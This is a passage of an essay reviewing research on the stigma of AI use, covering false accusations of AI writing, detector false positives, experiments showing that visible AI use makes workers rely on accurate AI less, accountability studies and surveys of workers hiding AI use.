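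Wikipedia editors have also begun to give less specific reasons for flagging text as suspected AI writing. In December 2025, they named a feature of the text in roughly 80 per cent of their reasons, but by September 2026 that share had fallen to under 20 per cent. Over the same period, the share in which they cited an outside authority, such as Wikipedia's list of signs or a noticeboard for suspected AI text, rose above 80 per cent. A writer flagged in this way may not know which passage to defend or correct.

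Some people try to win arguments by accusing the other person of using AI. The researchers showed students an exchange about whether it is ever acceptable to cut off contact with someone without explanation. In it, one person answered a qualified view with "this feels very chatgpt". Several students thought the remark was meant to dismiss the other person's opinion or end the discussion.

Wikipedia's list of signs now also helps people avoid detection. Humanizer, an add-on for AI agents, turns the list into numbered patterns to remove from a text. By 3 November 2026, it had more than 63,400 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and use stars to bookmark or endorse projects. Removing these patterns changes the style, but an invented source or a wrong figure can remain.

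Such tools could make a social penalty much less effective. In the earlier example, where AI was worth 10 units, a person would hide their use until the social loss reached 80 units. If a tool cut the effort of hiding from 2 units to 0.5 and the chance of discovery from 10 to 5 per cent, they would keep hiding it until the loss reached 190.

### Who is wrongly suspected?

In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) asked Americans to evaluate freelance writers from a profile and a sample press release. The freelancers were fictitious, but people had written all the press releases. The researchers made half of the releases sound more like AI by adding wordy descriptions and replacing common words with rarer ones. They also told participants that the freelancers might have used AI. Across three experiments, the 940 participants wrongly attributed between 35 and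 42 per cent of each group's samples to AI.

Readers suspected men more often than women (42 per cent compared with 35 per cent). Among software engineers, however, women suffered the larger penalty when reviewers knew about the AI, so the people suspected most may not be those who lose the most from it. Suspicion of Black and white freelancers did not differ significantly. Freelancers with East Asian names and photographs attracted more suspicion than white Americans (42 per cent compared with 35 per cent), but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for writing style.

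Readers were much less willing to hire freelancers they suspected of using AI, and this held for every group of freelancers. They rated their likelihood of hiring a freelancer at 70 to 80 out of 100 when they saw no sign of AI, and at about 40 when they were sure the freelancer had used it. Suspicion may not have caused the whole drop, because readers who disliked a press release might have been more inclined both to blame AI and to reject the writer.

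False suspicion also weakens the incentive to stop using AI. Suppose again that using AI benefits someone by 10 units and being thought an AI user harms them by 40. If readers suspect 40 per cent of AI users and nobody else, using AI carries an expected harm of 16, so the person stops. If readers also suspect 35 per cent of people who do not use AI, stopping reduces the expected harm only from 16 to 14. The person would lose a benefit of 10 to avoid a harm of 2, and so has good reason to continue.

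Detection software does not reliably solve this problem. Liang (2025), in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, describes an early test of seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 per cent of these essays as AI-generated, but they were almost perfectly accurate on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged had unusually low perplexity, meaning a language model could easily predict their words. Both AI and writers with a limited vocabulary tend to produce predictable text.

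Newer research shows that the rate of false alarms depends heavily on the detector. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts written by non-native English speakers between 2018 and 2022, a period they treated as largely free of AI writing. Four detectors flagged fewer than 1 per cent of the manuscripts, while six flagged more than 88 per cent. However, a detector can avoid false alarms by missing most AI text, and a test on human writing cannot reveal this.

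Park and colleagues also compared each manuscript with a version corrected by a professional editor. Editing reduced one detector's false alarm rate from 16.7 to 7.6 per cent but increased another's from 25.2 to 31.6 per cent. A writer who pays for human help can therefore become more likely to be accused of using AI. The study included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it cannot show whether the detectors were biased against non-native writers.

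Autistic people have reported similar accusations. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector, which flagged 1.9 per cent of posts from autism forums and 1.5 per cent of posts from general forums. When they cut the posts to the same length, the rates were 1.7 and 1.2 per cent. But they inferred who was autistic from the forum each person posted in, and the detector dates from 2019, so this is weak evidence of how current detectors treat autistic writers.

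Chambers and Kelley also cite a 2023 survey in which 10 per cent of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Twice as many Black teenagers as white or Latino teenagers reported this. Kadoma and colleagues found no such racial difference, but the readers in their study judged press releases by strangers, whereas teachers know their pupils and may let existing expectations affect their judgment.

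People who fear a false accusation may change how they work even if they never face one. *AI Could Have Written This* (Sarkar, 2025) describes a student who recorded her screen while writing assignments to prove that they were her own. Another student said he spent most of his time on each assignment rewording it so that a detector would not flag it. A Black high-school student avoided AI help with language learning, even though her course encouraged it, because she feared being accused of cheating. Stigma may have led her to rely on AI too little.

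### Is an accusation of AI use a class slur?

Sarkar argues that remarks such as "AI could have written this" work as classist slurs. Lawyers, academics, writers and other professionals owe part of their status to skills that take long, expensive training. AI threatens this status because it lets people without the same education do some of the same work. Professionals respond by shaming AI users as outsiders who do not deserve to compete. Sociologists call this boundary work, a term that first described how scientists separated science from what they considered non-science.

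In Sarkar's account, the people doing the shaming may not be aware of this motive. They may sincerely object that AI makes errors, lacks creativity or takes people's jobs, and these objections may be correct. Sarkar compares the shaming to sumptuary laws, which restricted what people of lower rank could wear or eat. Henry VIII, for example, barred anyone below the rank of knight from wearing crimson or blue velvet. Such laws became useful to the upper classes once other people could get the same goods.

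The stigma can hurt people who have not used AI. The word "delve" became notorious as a sign of ChatGPT's writing, but Nigerians pointed out that it is common in their English. A reader who treats the word as proof of AI use is therefore more likely to suspect a Nigerian writer.

Röttger and colleagues' results support part of this argument. AI made writers seem better educated and richer, so it obscures signs of class. It also helped most when the writer's own text made a weak impression. Writers who had seemed unconfident gained 18 points in perceived confidence, while those who had already seemed confident gained fewer than 3. A penalty on AI use would therefore take more away from people who write less fluently.

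The evidence that people shame AI users to protect the professions is weaker. Sarkar relies mainly on examples and social theory, and an unconscious motive is hard to test. Claessens and colleagues found that people object more to AI-written love letters than to AI-written code, the reverse of what we would expect if protecting the professions were the chief motive.

Their results fit better with the simpler explanation that readers want to know how much effort and feeling went into a message. Zhu and Molnar explain this with signalling theory, which holds that a signal is more credible when it takes effort to send and is hard to fake. A handwritten apology is better evidence of remorse than a text message because it takes more time and effort. If anyone can generate a moving apology in seconds, the recipient can no longer infer much from its wording. Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't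 Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written* points out that people use such evidence to make decisions about friendships, dating and work, so they have a fair interest in it whatever their social class.

Sarkar accepts that some criticism of AI use is justified, and warns that people could use the charge of classism to dismiss real complaints, such as those about slop (low-quality AI output passed on with little care). But wanting sincerity does not justify accusing someone because of a suspicious word, since readers are often wrong. AI use is also an unreliable measure of effort. An immigrant who spends an evening on an apology and asks AI to correct the grammar has worked harder than a fluent writer who writes one in two minutes. Glikson and Asscher's participants made some allowance for this kind of help, but they could do so only because they knew exactly what the AI had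 done.

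## Do people use AI better when others can see them use it?

The reader of an email usually has to guess how much of it came from AI, but some workplace software lets supervisors see when workers follow AI recommendations. A program that recommends diagnoses or bail decisions, for example, can record every case in which the professional changed their answer to match. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, modelled how workers should respond to this kind of exposure, then ran a field experiment to observe their actual behavior.

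### When can a penalty improve decisions?

In Almog's model, a worker answers a question and then sees an AI's answer. The worker's confidence in their own answer is *p*, and the AI is right with probability κ (kappa). If the answers differ, the worker can keep their own or switch to the AI's. Accuracy is highest if the worker switches whenever *p* is at most κ. When the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, a worker who is 60 per cent sure should switch and one who is 80 per cent sure should not.

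Now suppose an evaluator can see how often the worker switches and thinks less of them for it. This penalty, λ (lambda), is measured in units of accuracy, so if λ is 0.2, ten extra switches hurt the worker's standing as much as two extra wrong answers. Switching is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by at least λ, so the cutoff falls from κ to κ − λ. The worker who is 60 per cent sure would gain 10 percentage points of accuracy by switching, but the penalty is equivalent to losing 20, so they keep the answer that is less likely to be correct.

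In this model every penalty lowers accuracy, because Almog assumes that workers would otherwise switch at exactly the right point. People who overrely on AI don't, so we add one term to cover them, which is not in Almog's paper. Suppose a worker trusts the AI too much by an amount *b* (not the benefit *b* in the earlier example about hiding). This worker's cutoff is κ + *b* without a penalty and κ + *b* − λ with one.

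Suppose the worker's confidence is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1 and is well founded, so they are right on 60 per cent of the questions they feel 60 per cent sure about. With a cutoff of τ (tau), the worker uses the AI's answer on a share τ of questions and gets κτ right that way. On the remaining share, 1 − τ, their confidence averages (1 + τ)/2, which adds (1 − τ²)/2. Overall accuracy is κτ + (1 − τ²)/2. (Where the two answers agree, it makes no difference whose the worker uses.) Accuracy peaks at τ = κ, and a cutoff at a distance *d* from the peak lowers accuracy by *d*²/2.

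The table applies this to an AI that is right 70 per cent of the time. One worker trusts it too much by 0.2, and the other trusts it the right amount.

| Penalty λ | Accuracy of the overtrusting worker (cutoff) | Accuracy of the well-judged worker (cutoff) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.725 (0.9) | 0.745 (0.7) |
| 0.1 | 0.740 (0.8) | 0.740 (0.6) |
| 0.2 | 0.745 (0.7) | 0.725 (0.5) |
| 0.4 | 0.725 (0.5) | 0.665 (0.3) |
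| 0.6 | 0.665 (0.3) | 0.565 (0.1) |

A penalty helps the overtrusting worker only if λ is between 0 and 2*b* (0.4 here), and helps most when λ equals *b*. Beyond 2*b*, the worker rejects so much good advice that they would have been better off overtrusting the AI. Any penalty makes the other worker less accurate.

It is hard to apply a social penalty only to people who trust the AI too much. Suppose one worker in an office trusts the AI too much by 0.2, another trusts it too little by 0.2, and both have an accuracy of 0.725. A penalty of 0.2 raises the first worker's accuracy to 0.745 but lowers the second's to 0.665. When everyone responds to the same penalty in the same way, it can raise the office's average accuracy only if people trust the AI too much on average.

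The model leaves out the possibility that people who know they are being watched might think harder, and so get better at telling which of the AI's answers are right. A penalty could then improve decisions even among people who already had the right cutoff. Almog's experiment was able to check for this.

### What workers did when an evaluator could see their AI use

In July 2025 Almog hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, one of whom later withdrew their data. Each earned $10 for sorting 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. After each answer, they saw the AI's answer and could switch to it if the two differed. Almog told them, truthfully, that the AI was right 85 per cent of the time.

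Workers also knew that a human resources specialist would score them and that 30 per cent of them would get a second job at double the pay. For 150 workers, the specialist would see only how many of their final answers were correct. For the other 299, the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told all of them that the specialist had to judge who would be most accurate if they repeated the task with the same AI, so the stated criterion gave them no reason to worry about switching too often.

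| | AI use private | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when the answers differed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| First answer correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final answer correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who beat the AI's 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Workers relied on the AI less and made more mistakes when the specialist could see them using it. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but the small rise in the accuracy of those answers could easily be due to chance. They did not spend longer considering the AI's suggestions.

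To test whether workers with visible AI use had become choosier, Almog took the data from workers whose AI use was private and cancelled 14 per cent of their switches at random. This cut their accuracy gain from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost the same as the 20.3 points gained by workers with visible AI use. Visibility therefore reduced AI use without making workers better at using it. Workers could not hide their use, because the software recorded every switch.

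Workers whose AI use was visible behaved the same whether or not they were reassured about their reputation. Half of them read that the specialist knew all the candidates had strong records on Upwork, which Almog expected would make one more switch matter less to their reputation. Many of these workers later explained that the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI.

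Another part of the experiment suggests that workers were afraid of seeming to lack confidence in their own judgment. After finishing the task, they chose a sentence for their public Upwork feedback that described them as hard-working, skilled or confident in their own judgment. Only 11.9 per cent of the private group chose confidence, compared with 25.8 per cent of the other groups, who had learned that the feedback would also show whether they used AI more than average. The instructions had warned these workers that heavy AI use might concern future employers. That could explain why they wanted to protect themselves, but not why more of them chose confidence and fewer chose effort or skill.

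Fear of looking unsure is a poor basis for careful AI use because it gives people a reason to stand by their first answer, even if they privately doubt it. Someone who worries about looking lazy, by contrast, can respond by checking the AI's answers more thoroughly.

### The workers as judges

The workers were right to expect a penalty, at least from each other. Almog rehired some of them and asked 93 who had worked under visible conditions to score 20 real workers from 0 to 100, based on accuracy and rate of switching. These judges earned 25 cents for each correct answer their partner gave in a second job, and they were more likely to be paired with a worker they had scored highly. Even so, they penalised AI use. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a worker's score by 1 point, and each extra percentage point of switching lowered it by 0.36. Of the 70 judges whose scores clearly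 responded to AI use, 69 marked workers down for it.

Some of this may have been reasonable inference. If two workers have the same final accuracy, the one who switched less probably got more answers right alone. But that worker may also have been ignoring good advice, which would reduce accuracy just as much in a second job with the same AI.

The judges' scores also allow a rough check on the model. They imply a λ of 0.36, which means that under the model a worker would give up a switch only if doing so meant losing less than 0.36 of a correct answer. The workers with visible AI use switched 4.3 percentage points less and lost 2.7 points of accuracy, so they lost about 0.63 of a correct answer for each switch they gave up. On the judges' scale, they gained about 1.5 points for using less AI and lost 2.7 for being less accurate, so they would have scored better by ignoring the audience. Either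 they expected the specialist to penalize AI use much more harshly, or they gave up the wrong switches, as the comparison with random cancellations suggests.

### Could the experiment have found a benefit?

Almog's experiment is strong evidence that visibility can cause underreliance. It is much weaker evidence about whether visibility can reduce overreliance, because the workers overrelied very little to begin with. No worker alone was as accurate as the AI. Even when nobody could see their AI use, workers were about six percentage points less accurate than they would have been if they had accepted every suggestion. In the extended model, *b* was already negative on average without the penalty, so adding one could only make things worse.

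In the private group, switching answers on 30.5 per cent of the images raised accuracy by 23.8 percentage points, a net gain of 78 correct answers for every 100 switches. At most 11 of every 100 switches can have replaced a right answer with a wrong one, because the other 89 would all have to correct mistakes to produce that net gain. Harmful switches therefore affected at most about 3 images in every 100, so a penalty that prevented every harmful switch and no others could have raised accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points.

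A stigma on following the algorithm would probably do damage in the American bail system, too. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges' overrides were no better than random.

Many uses of chatbots differ from what Almog's workers were doing. Shaw and Nave's participants, for example, usually accepted an AI assistant's faulty reasoning. A social penalty could help much more in such cases, but Almog's study didn't test them.

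An earlier experiment, reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), has the same limitation, although it separates embarrassment from self-interest. In it, 220 Americans did a similar image task with an AI that was again right 85 per cent of the time. They could win a $5 bonus if one randomly chosen answer was correct. Everyone had to join a short video call at the end to learn whether they had won, but half knew that the caller would also go over how often they had followed the AI and compare it with the average.

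This group had no job to win and would probably never meet the caller again. They still switched less often, on 39.5 per cent of images compared with 44 per cent in the other group, and were less accurate, at 78.2 per cent compared with 80.9. Almog estimates that when the call led them to ignore the AI, their own answers were right only about a quarter of the time. Only non-white participants showed the effect, but this pattern did not appear among the Upwork workers, so it may have been chance.

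Extra effort could also do little to improve accuracy on this task. Almog chose it partly for that reason, so that any change in accuracy would come from how people used the AI. Participants who took longer over their first answers were slightly less accurate. Thinking harder might help more with a legal brief or a spreadsheet, where a careful reader can find the mistakes.

### What happens when the AI is often wrong?

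Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, set up a task in which accepting every AI suggestion was a serious mistake. Students in a data science course at an American university wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, suggested eight changes. The researchers had instructed it to make four of them good and four flawed. One flawed suggestion cited an invented or irrelevant theory with fake references. Others recommended data unrelated to the proposal, drew an illogical conclusion from possible results or put the main hypothesis in the wrong place.

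The main comparison involved 129 students. Half only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while the other half also had to write a brief reason for each decision. Students who had to give reasons accepted 41 per cent of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65 per cent for those who didn't. They also accepted slightly more of the good suggestions (86 per cent compared with 81 per cent), but this difference was not statistically significant.

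The second group judged suggestions better than the first, an improvement that Almog's workers did not show. If accepting a good suggestion and rejecting a flawed one both count as correct, the first group made about 4.6 correct decisions out of 8 and the second about 5.8. The second group also accepted fewer suggestions, 5.1 compared with the first group's 5.8, but that alone would not have helped. If the first group had cut its acceptances to 5.1 by dropping good and flawed suggestions at the same rate, it would still have made about 4.6 correct decisions.

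The responses were anonymous, so fear for their reputations does not explain why the students in the second group improved. Both groups also expected to discuss the exercise in class. The difference was that one group had to stop and find a reason, which people can do without any stigma. A workplace might get a similar benefit by asking people to explain why they accepted an AI's suggestion, whether or not anyone thinks less of them for using AI.

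But many of the reasons were shallow. One student accepted the fake theory because "extra evidence always nice". Some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same phrase, "Not really necessary", which doesn't show that they had spotted the flaws. About 16 per cent of the students who had to give reasons still accepted all eight suggestions, usually after about two minutes, while others in their group typically took about five. Tao and colleagues conclude that requiring reasons reduced uncritical acceptance but did not eliminate it.

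Paying people for accuracy also helps. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, access to AI advice reduced accuracy by 17 percentage points when nothing was at stake and by 11 when participants could earn money, so the incentive reduced the loss by about a third.

### Does it help to answer to someone?

Psychologists were studying accountability, the expectation that one may have to justify one's decisions to others, long before chatbots existed. Lerner (2003) reviewed this research and argued that accountability can reduce bias, have no effect on it or increase it, depending on the circumstances. Experiments with cockpit automation, which also raised the worry that people trust machines too much, produced similarly mixed results.

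*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students flew simulated flights, either alone or in pairs. A computer aid told them when to respond to the instruments. It gave six wrong instructions and failed to announce six events. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments were always right, so they could have caught every mistake by looking at the screen.

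The students followed an average of 3.25 of the aid's six wrong instructions and overlooked 1.85 of the six events it missed. Working with a partner made no detectable difference to either number. Telling the students that they had to verify the aid's instructions, or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one, did not clearly help either. The only intervention that helped was explaining in advance that people tend to trust such aids too much and how this leads to mistakes. Students who received this explanation followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after the normal training. It did not reduce the number of missed events they overlooked.

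Having a partner was a weak test of social pressure, because the partner shared responsibility for the flight and was busy with multiplication problems instead of judging the pilot. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested social pressure more directly by making some professional pilots accountable for their performance in simulated flights, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation and made fewer errors, whether or not the researchers had put them in the accountable group. But conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, so this does not prove that feeling accountable caused the checking.

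Other experiments had more encouraging results. In a thesis on accountability and automation, Wilkins cites a study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick and another by Shah and Bliss as evidence that accountability can improve performance. The second, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, is especially relevant because its aid was often wrong. In a simulated combat task, 52 undergraduates worked with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Better performance in such a task could come from searching the screen more carefully rather than from judging the aid better.

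These studies held people accountable for the result of their work, whereas colleagues who sneer at AI use hold them accountable for using the tool. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) found that the two do not always go together. They paid 208 Americans to write captions for 20 images. Half knew that a graduate student would grade their captions, and half knew that ChatGPT would. The best 30 per cent of captions for each image earned a $1 bonus. The grader would judge how interesting, accurate and effortful the captions were, and the instructions mentioned no penalty for using AI.

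Workers with a human grader spent 94 seconds on each caption, compared with 85 for those with an AI grader, and wrote slightly less. Their captions were also better for their length, according to both human and AI ratings. Workers with an AI grader were nearly twice as likely to paste in text, which suggests they used outside tools such as chatbots more often.

Captions written with outside tools tended to be better than the rest, so lower AI use does not explain why people did better work for a human audience. It seems more likely that they took more care because a person would read the result. If so, the same employee might write a better report for a manager who reads it closely than for one who only asks whether AI wrote it.

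### Audiences that approve of AI

Visibility can also increase reliance on AI. In Almog's model, λ becomes negative if the evaluator rewards AI use, and workers then switch to the AI's answer when they should have kept their own. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced competitive elections. Just before an election, the judges became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. The judges' behavior returned to normal soon afterwards.

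Judges have an obvious reason to behave this way, since voters may blame them if a released defendant commits a crime but are unlikely to hear about a detained defendant who would have caused no trouble. Judges can also defend a decision by pointing to the algorithm's recommendation. Yet following the algorithm more often made little difference to how many defendants committed misconduct before trial. The researchers concluded that public scrutiny, at least from partisan elections, does not lead judges to use algorithms more effectively. The election also changed the judges' incentives, so this is weaker evidence about visibility alone than Almog's experiment.

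Peer norms can also push people toward AI or away from it. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) describes an online experiment in which choosing AI increased people's regret, but less so when AI use was the norm. It also cites Bogard and Shu's finding that a norm in favour of algorithms can reverse people's aversion to them. Because neither kind of norm depends on how often the AI is right, an office that admires AI use could encourage people to accept the AI's mistakes, and one that despises it could lead them to reject good answers.

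### Might people learn more?

A penalty that makes people somewhat less accurate now could still be worthwhile if it makes them practise. If being watched made people attempt problems themselves instead of asking AI for answers, as many of Liu and colleagues' participants did, they might make more mistakes at first and fewer later.

None of the visibility experiments tested whether people work better without AI after others have seen them use it. Almog's workers spent a little longer on their first answers when others could see their AI use, but there is little to learn from identifying blurred ovens, and the job lasted about half an hour. Tao and colleagues measured which suggestions students accepted, but did not test whether giving reasons helped them write better proposals later without AI. A direct test would randomly assign some learners to have their AI use visible to teachers or colleagues,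 then take the AI away from both groups and compare how well they do.

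## How much AI use at work is hidden, and does stigma explain it?

The workers in Almog's study could not hide their AI use, but most office workers can open a chatbot on their own phone. Stigma may therefore affect whether they admit to using AI more than whether they use it.

### When does it pay to hide AI use?

The sketch below adds a penalty for deceit to the earlier choice between open use, hidden use and no use. Its numbers are illustrative. The value of AI to the worker, *V*, is 10, the social penalty for using it, *S*, is 12, and the effort of hiding that use, *h*, is 1. A worker who hides AI use gets caught with probability *q*, and then suffers both *S* and an extra penalty for the deceit, *K*, which is 5.

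| Choice | Payoff | If *q* = 0.2 | If *q* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open use | *V* − *S* | −2 | −2 |
| Hidden use | *V* − *h* − *q*(*S* + *K*) | 5.6 | −4.6 |
| No use | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The worker hides AI use if the chance of getting caught is below about 53 per cent and stops using AI if it is higher. The extra penalty for deceit is realistic, since Schilke and Reimann found that people lose more trust when their AI use is exposed than when they disclose it themselves.

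In this example, the same stigma deters far more people from using AI when hiding it is hard. Workers who use AI choose whichever carries the smaller penalty, open or hidden use. The penalty for open use is 12 units. With a 20 per cent chance of getting caught, the penalty for hidden use is 4.4, so everyone who values AI at more than 4.4 hides their use and everyone else stops. With an 80 per cent chance, the penalty for hidden use is 14.6, so nobody hides. People who value AI at more than 12 use it openly, and the rest stop.

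Stigma first deters the people who value AI least, who may not be the people AI harms most. Suppose one analyst asks a chatbot to check her grammar, which is worth 3 units to her, and another has it write whole reports that she sends off unread, which is worth 10. A 20 per cent chance of getting caught might be enough to stop the first analyst, while the second keeps using AI and hides it. Their employer would rather the second analyst had stopped and the first had continued. The second analyst may also overestimate what AI is worth to her, because she never sees its mistakes.

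Her colleagues could get her to disclose her AI use, but only by cutting the penalty from 12 to below 2.5, because above that she is still better off hiding it.

Getting caught using AI seems fairly unlikely in much office work. Zhu and Molnar's readers rarely suspected AI when nobody mentioned it. Ailie Murray, an employment lawyer, points out in Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) that employers often lack evidence when employees use ChatGPT on their own phones. Half of the respondents to PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026) had used AI on a personal device for work tasks. If the sketch is roughly right, hidden use should be common.

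### What did the surveys ask?

In surveys from 2025 and 2026, the share of workers who keep quiet about using AI ranged from about 20 to 80 per cent. Most were run by companies that sell workplace software, including Ivanti, Cornerstone (2025), PagerDuty, Atlassian and WalkMe, whose results appear in Lichtenberg (2025), *‘AI shame’ is running rampant in the corporate sector*. Ipsos ran a poll for the Guardian, which Booth (2025) describes in *Third of workers coy about revealing their use of AI, says survey*. The largest survey, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues' *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries and was a University of Melbourne project with the consultancy KPMG.

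| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues, winter 2024–25 | Workers who use AI, 47 countries | Had passed off AI content as their own or avoided revealing AI use | 57% |
| Ivanti, 2025 | Workers who use generative AI | Keep it secret from their employer | 32% |
| WalkMe, from Lichtenberg, 2025 | Over 1,000 US workers | Hide AI use to avoid judgment | 49% |
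| Ipsos, from Booth, 2025 | Over 1,500 British workers | Do not discuss their AI use with bosses | 33% |
| Cornerstone, 2025 | UK workers who use AI | Do not always tell a manager or colleagues | 81% |
| PagerDuty, April 2026 | 1,250 office workers at large firms, four countries | Had shared AI-assisted work without saying so | 38% |
| Atlassian, spring 2026 | 1,006 US office workers | Are not open about AI use with managers and peers | 20–25% |

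Much of the spread comes from the wording. Cornerstone's 81 per cent includes anyone who has ever left AI use unmentioned, even someone who tells a manager about it every week. In the same survey, 38 per cent of AI users said they never felt embarrassed about using it. The two figures add up to 119 per cent, so at least 19 per cent of users had sometimes not mentioned their AI use but never felt embarrassed about it.

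The WalkMe question combined hiding AI use with fear of judgment, so a worker who hid it because of a company ban would have had to either deny hiding it or agree that the reason was fear of judgment. The University of Melbourne and KPMG figure merges two behaviours and counts people who did either only rarely. About 40 per cent reported each behaviour at least sometimes. Not discussing AI with a boss, as in the Ipsos poll, may not be concealment, since many people never discuss routine tools such as a spellchecker with their boss.

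Fortune (2025) reported that nearly a third of workers keep their AI use secret, but Ivanti's figure of 32 per cent covers only workers who use generative AI at work. According to EMARKETER's *AI at work*, 42 per cent of employees in the six countries used AI, so the secret users were about 13 per cent of all employees.

Atlassian's respondents were much more open about using AI than the others, although its own experiment found a steep penalty for disclosing AI use. The gap between WalkMe's and Atlassian's figures isn't evidence that hiding fell between 2025 and 2026, because the two companies asked different questions of different people. Their commercial interests don't easily explain the gap either, since both sell workplace software and argue that employers need to deal with the stigma.

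One possible explanation is that people disclose their AI use to colleagues they know will approve. Another is that, like most of the engineers Acar and colleagues surveyed, they don't foresee the penalty. A third is that some workers find AI valuable enough to accept the loss of standing.

All these figures also depend on workers telling researchers about AI use they may hide from their managers. The University of Melbourne and KPMG warn that even an anonymous survey may understate inappropriate use. Students also deny using AI when their teachers forbid it, according to Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds*. Read cautiously, the workplace surveys suggest that between a fifth and a half of office workers who use AI have deliberately hidden it at some point, and that far fewer hide it all the time.

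### Do 69 per cent of workers hide their AI use?

A much higher figure appeared on the website canrobotstakemyjob.pages.dev, which ran the headline "69% of Workers Hide AI Use" above an account of research by the AI company Anthropic. In that research, Anthropic's model Claude interviewed 1,250 professionals, and 69 per cent of the general sample of 1,000 *mentioned* the social stigma that can come with using AI at work (Anthropic, 2025). An AI analysis tool read the transcripts and counted the mentions.

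People can mention a stigma without hiding their own AI use. A salesperson told the interviewer that colleagues thought slightly less of people who sent AI-written emails, which describes the colleagues' attitudes but does not show that the salesperson hid anything. Some interviewees clearly did hide their use. A fact-checker said nothing when a colleague expressed hatred of AI, and explained, "I don't tell anyone my process." Anthropic did not report how many interviewees hid their use. It recruited participants through online platforms for paid tasks, so they may have been more used to AI than most workers.

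PagerDuty's survey results changed in a similar way when they were reported. Among respondents who had used AI for work, 66 per cent had used tools that they believed company policy did not allow. *'Intentionally hide using AI'* (Udinmwen, 2026) described this as two-thirds of office workers "secretly using banned AI tools". But 53 per cent of those who had used such tools said they had received informal feedback as a result, and 48 per cent said they had faced formal consequences such as a warning. Many of them, then, either had not hidden their use or had been found out.

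Rule-breaking also looks much less common in a larger survey. In Deloitte's 2026 survey of 25,000 UK workers, almost one in ten had used an AI tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of. Since 63 per cent had used AI at work, that is roughly 15 per cent of users. PagerDuty, by contrast, surveyed only companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, and most respondents said their company had an AI policy.

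### Is stigma the reason?

The best evidence on motives comes from people who said they hid their use and explained why. Among Ivanti's secret users, 36 per cent liked having a "secret advantage", 30 per cent worried that their job might be cut and 27 per cent did not want others to question their ability. EMARKETER adds that 24 per cent cited the negative public perception of AI. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent, so people could evidently give more than one reason.

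The last two reasons are the ones connected with stigma. Between 27 and 51 per cent of the secret users gave at least one of them, depending on how many gave both. That is 9 to 16 per cent of everyone who used generative AI at work. Stigma is therefore a common reason for secrecy in this survey, but it may not explain most of the secrecy.

The other motives for hiding AI use need different remedies. Someone who hides it to keep an advantage over colleagues would have no reason to stop if everyone admired it. Admiration would not remove the fear of replacement either, since a manager can admire an employee's skill with AI and still decide that the job no longer needs a person. In Deloitte's survey, 63 per cent worried that their manager might think AI could do their job. Paul Lee, who ran the survey, says this contributes to a "stigma" around AI, but these workers fear losing their jobs rather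 than being thought lazy.

Workplace rules also explain some of the secrecy. When PagerDuty asked AI users why they might hide their use, 33 per cent cited avoiding scrutiny from managers, one of the most common answers, and 30 per cent named restrictive policies or the judgment of coworkers. In addition, 29 per cent were unsure whether their employer allowed AI, and 29 per cent said they would not hide their use. A wish to avoid scrutiny could reflect stigma or a fear of getting caught breaking the rules.

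Some people don't mention their AI use because they see no need to. In a survey by the software company Slingshot, 45 per cent of employees said they kept their AI use to themselves. According to BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work*, workers aged 18 to 28 mainly feared being judged (47 per cent) or seeming to cut corners (44 per cent), while older workers mostly didn't feel the need to tell anyone. The survey had only 500 respondents, so each age group was small, but the difference fits the idea that people with an established reputation have less to lose.

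Executives fit that idea less well. In the WalkMe survey, 53 per cent of top executives hid their AI use, slightly more than employees in general. They also used AI most often, which gave them more occasions to hide it.

People also hide AI use to protect their privacy, particularly outside work. In *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024), 36 per cent of people's reports of secret chatbot use concerned sensitive topics and only 15 per cent concerned work tasks. Someone who asks a chatbot about an illness may want to keep the illness private without being ashamed of using AI.

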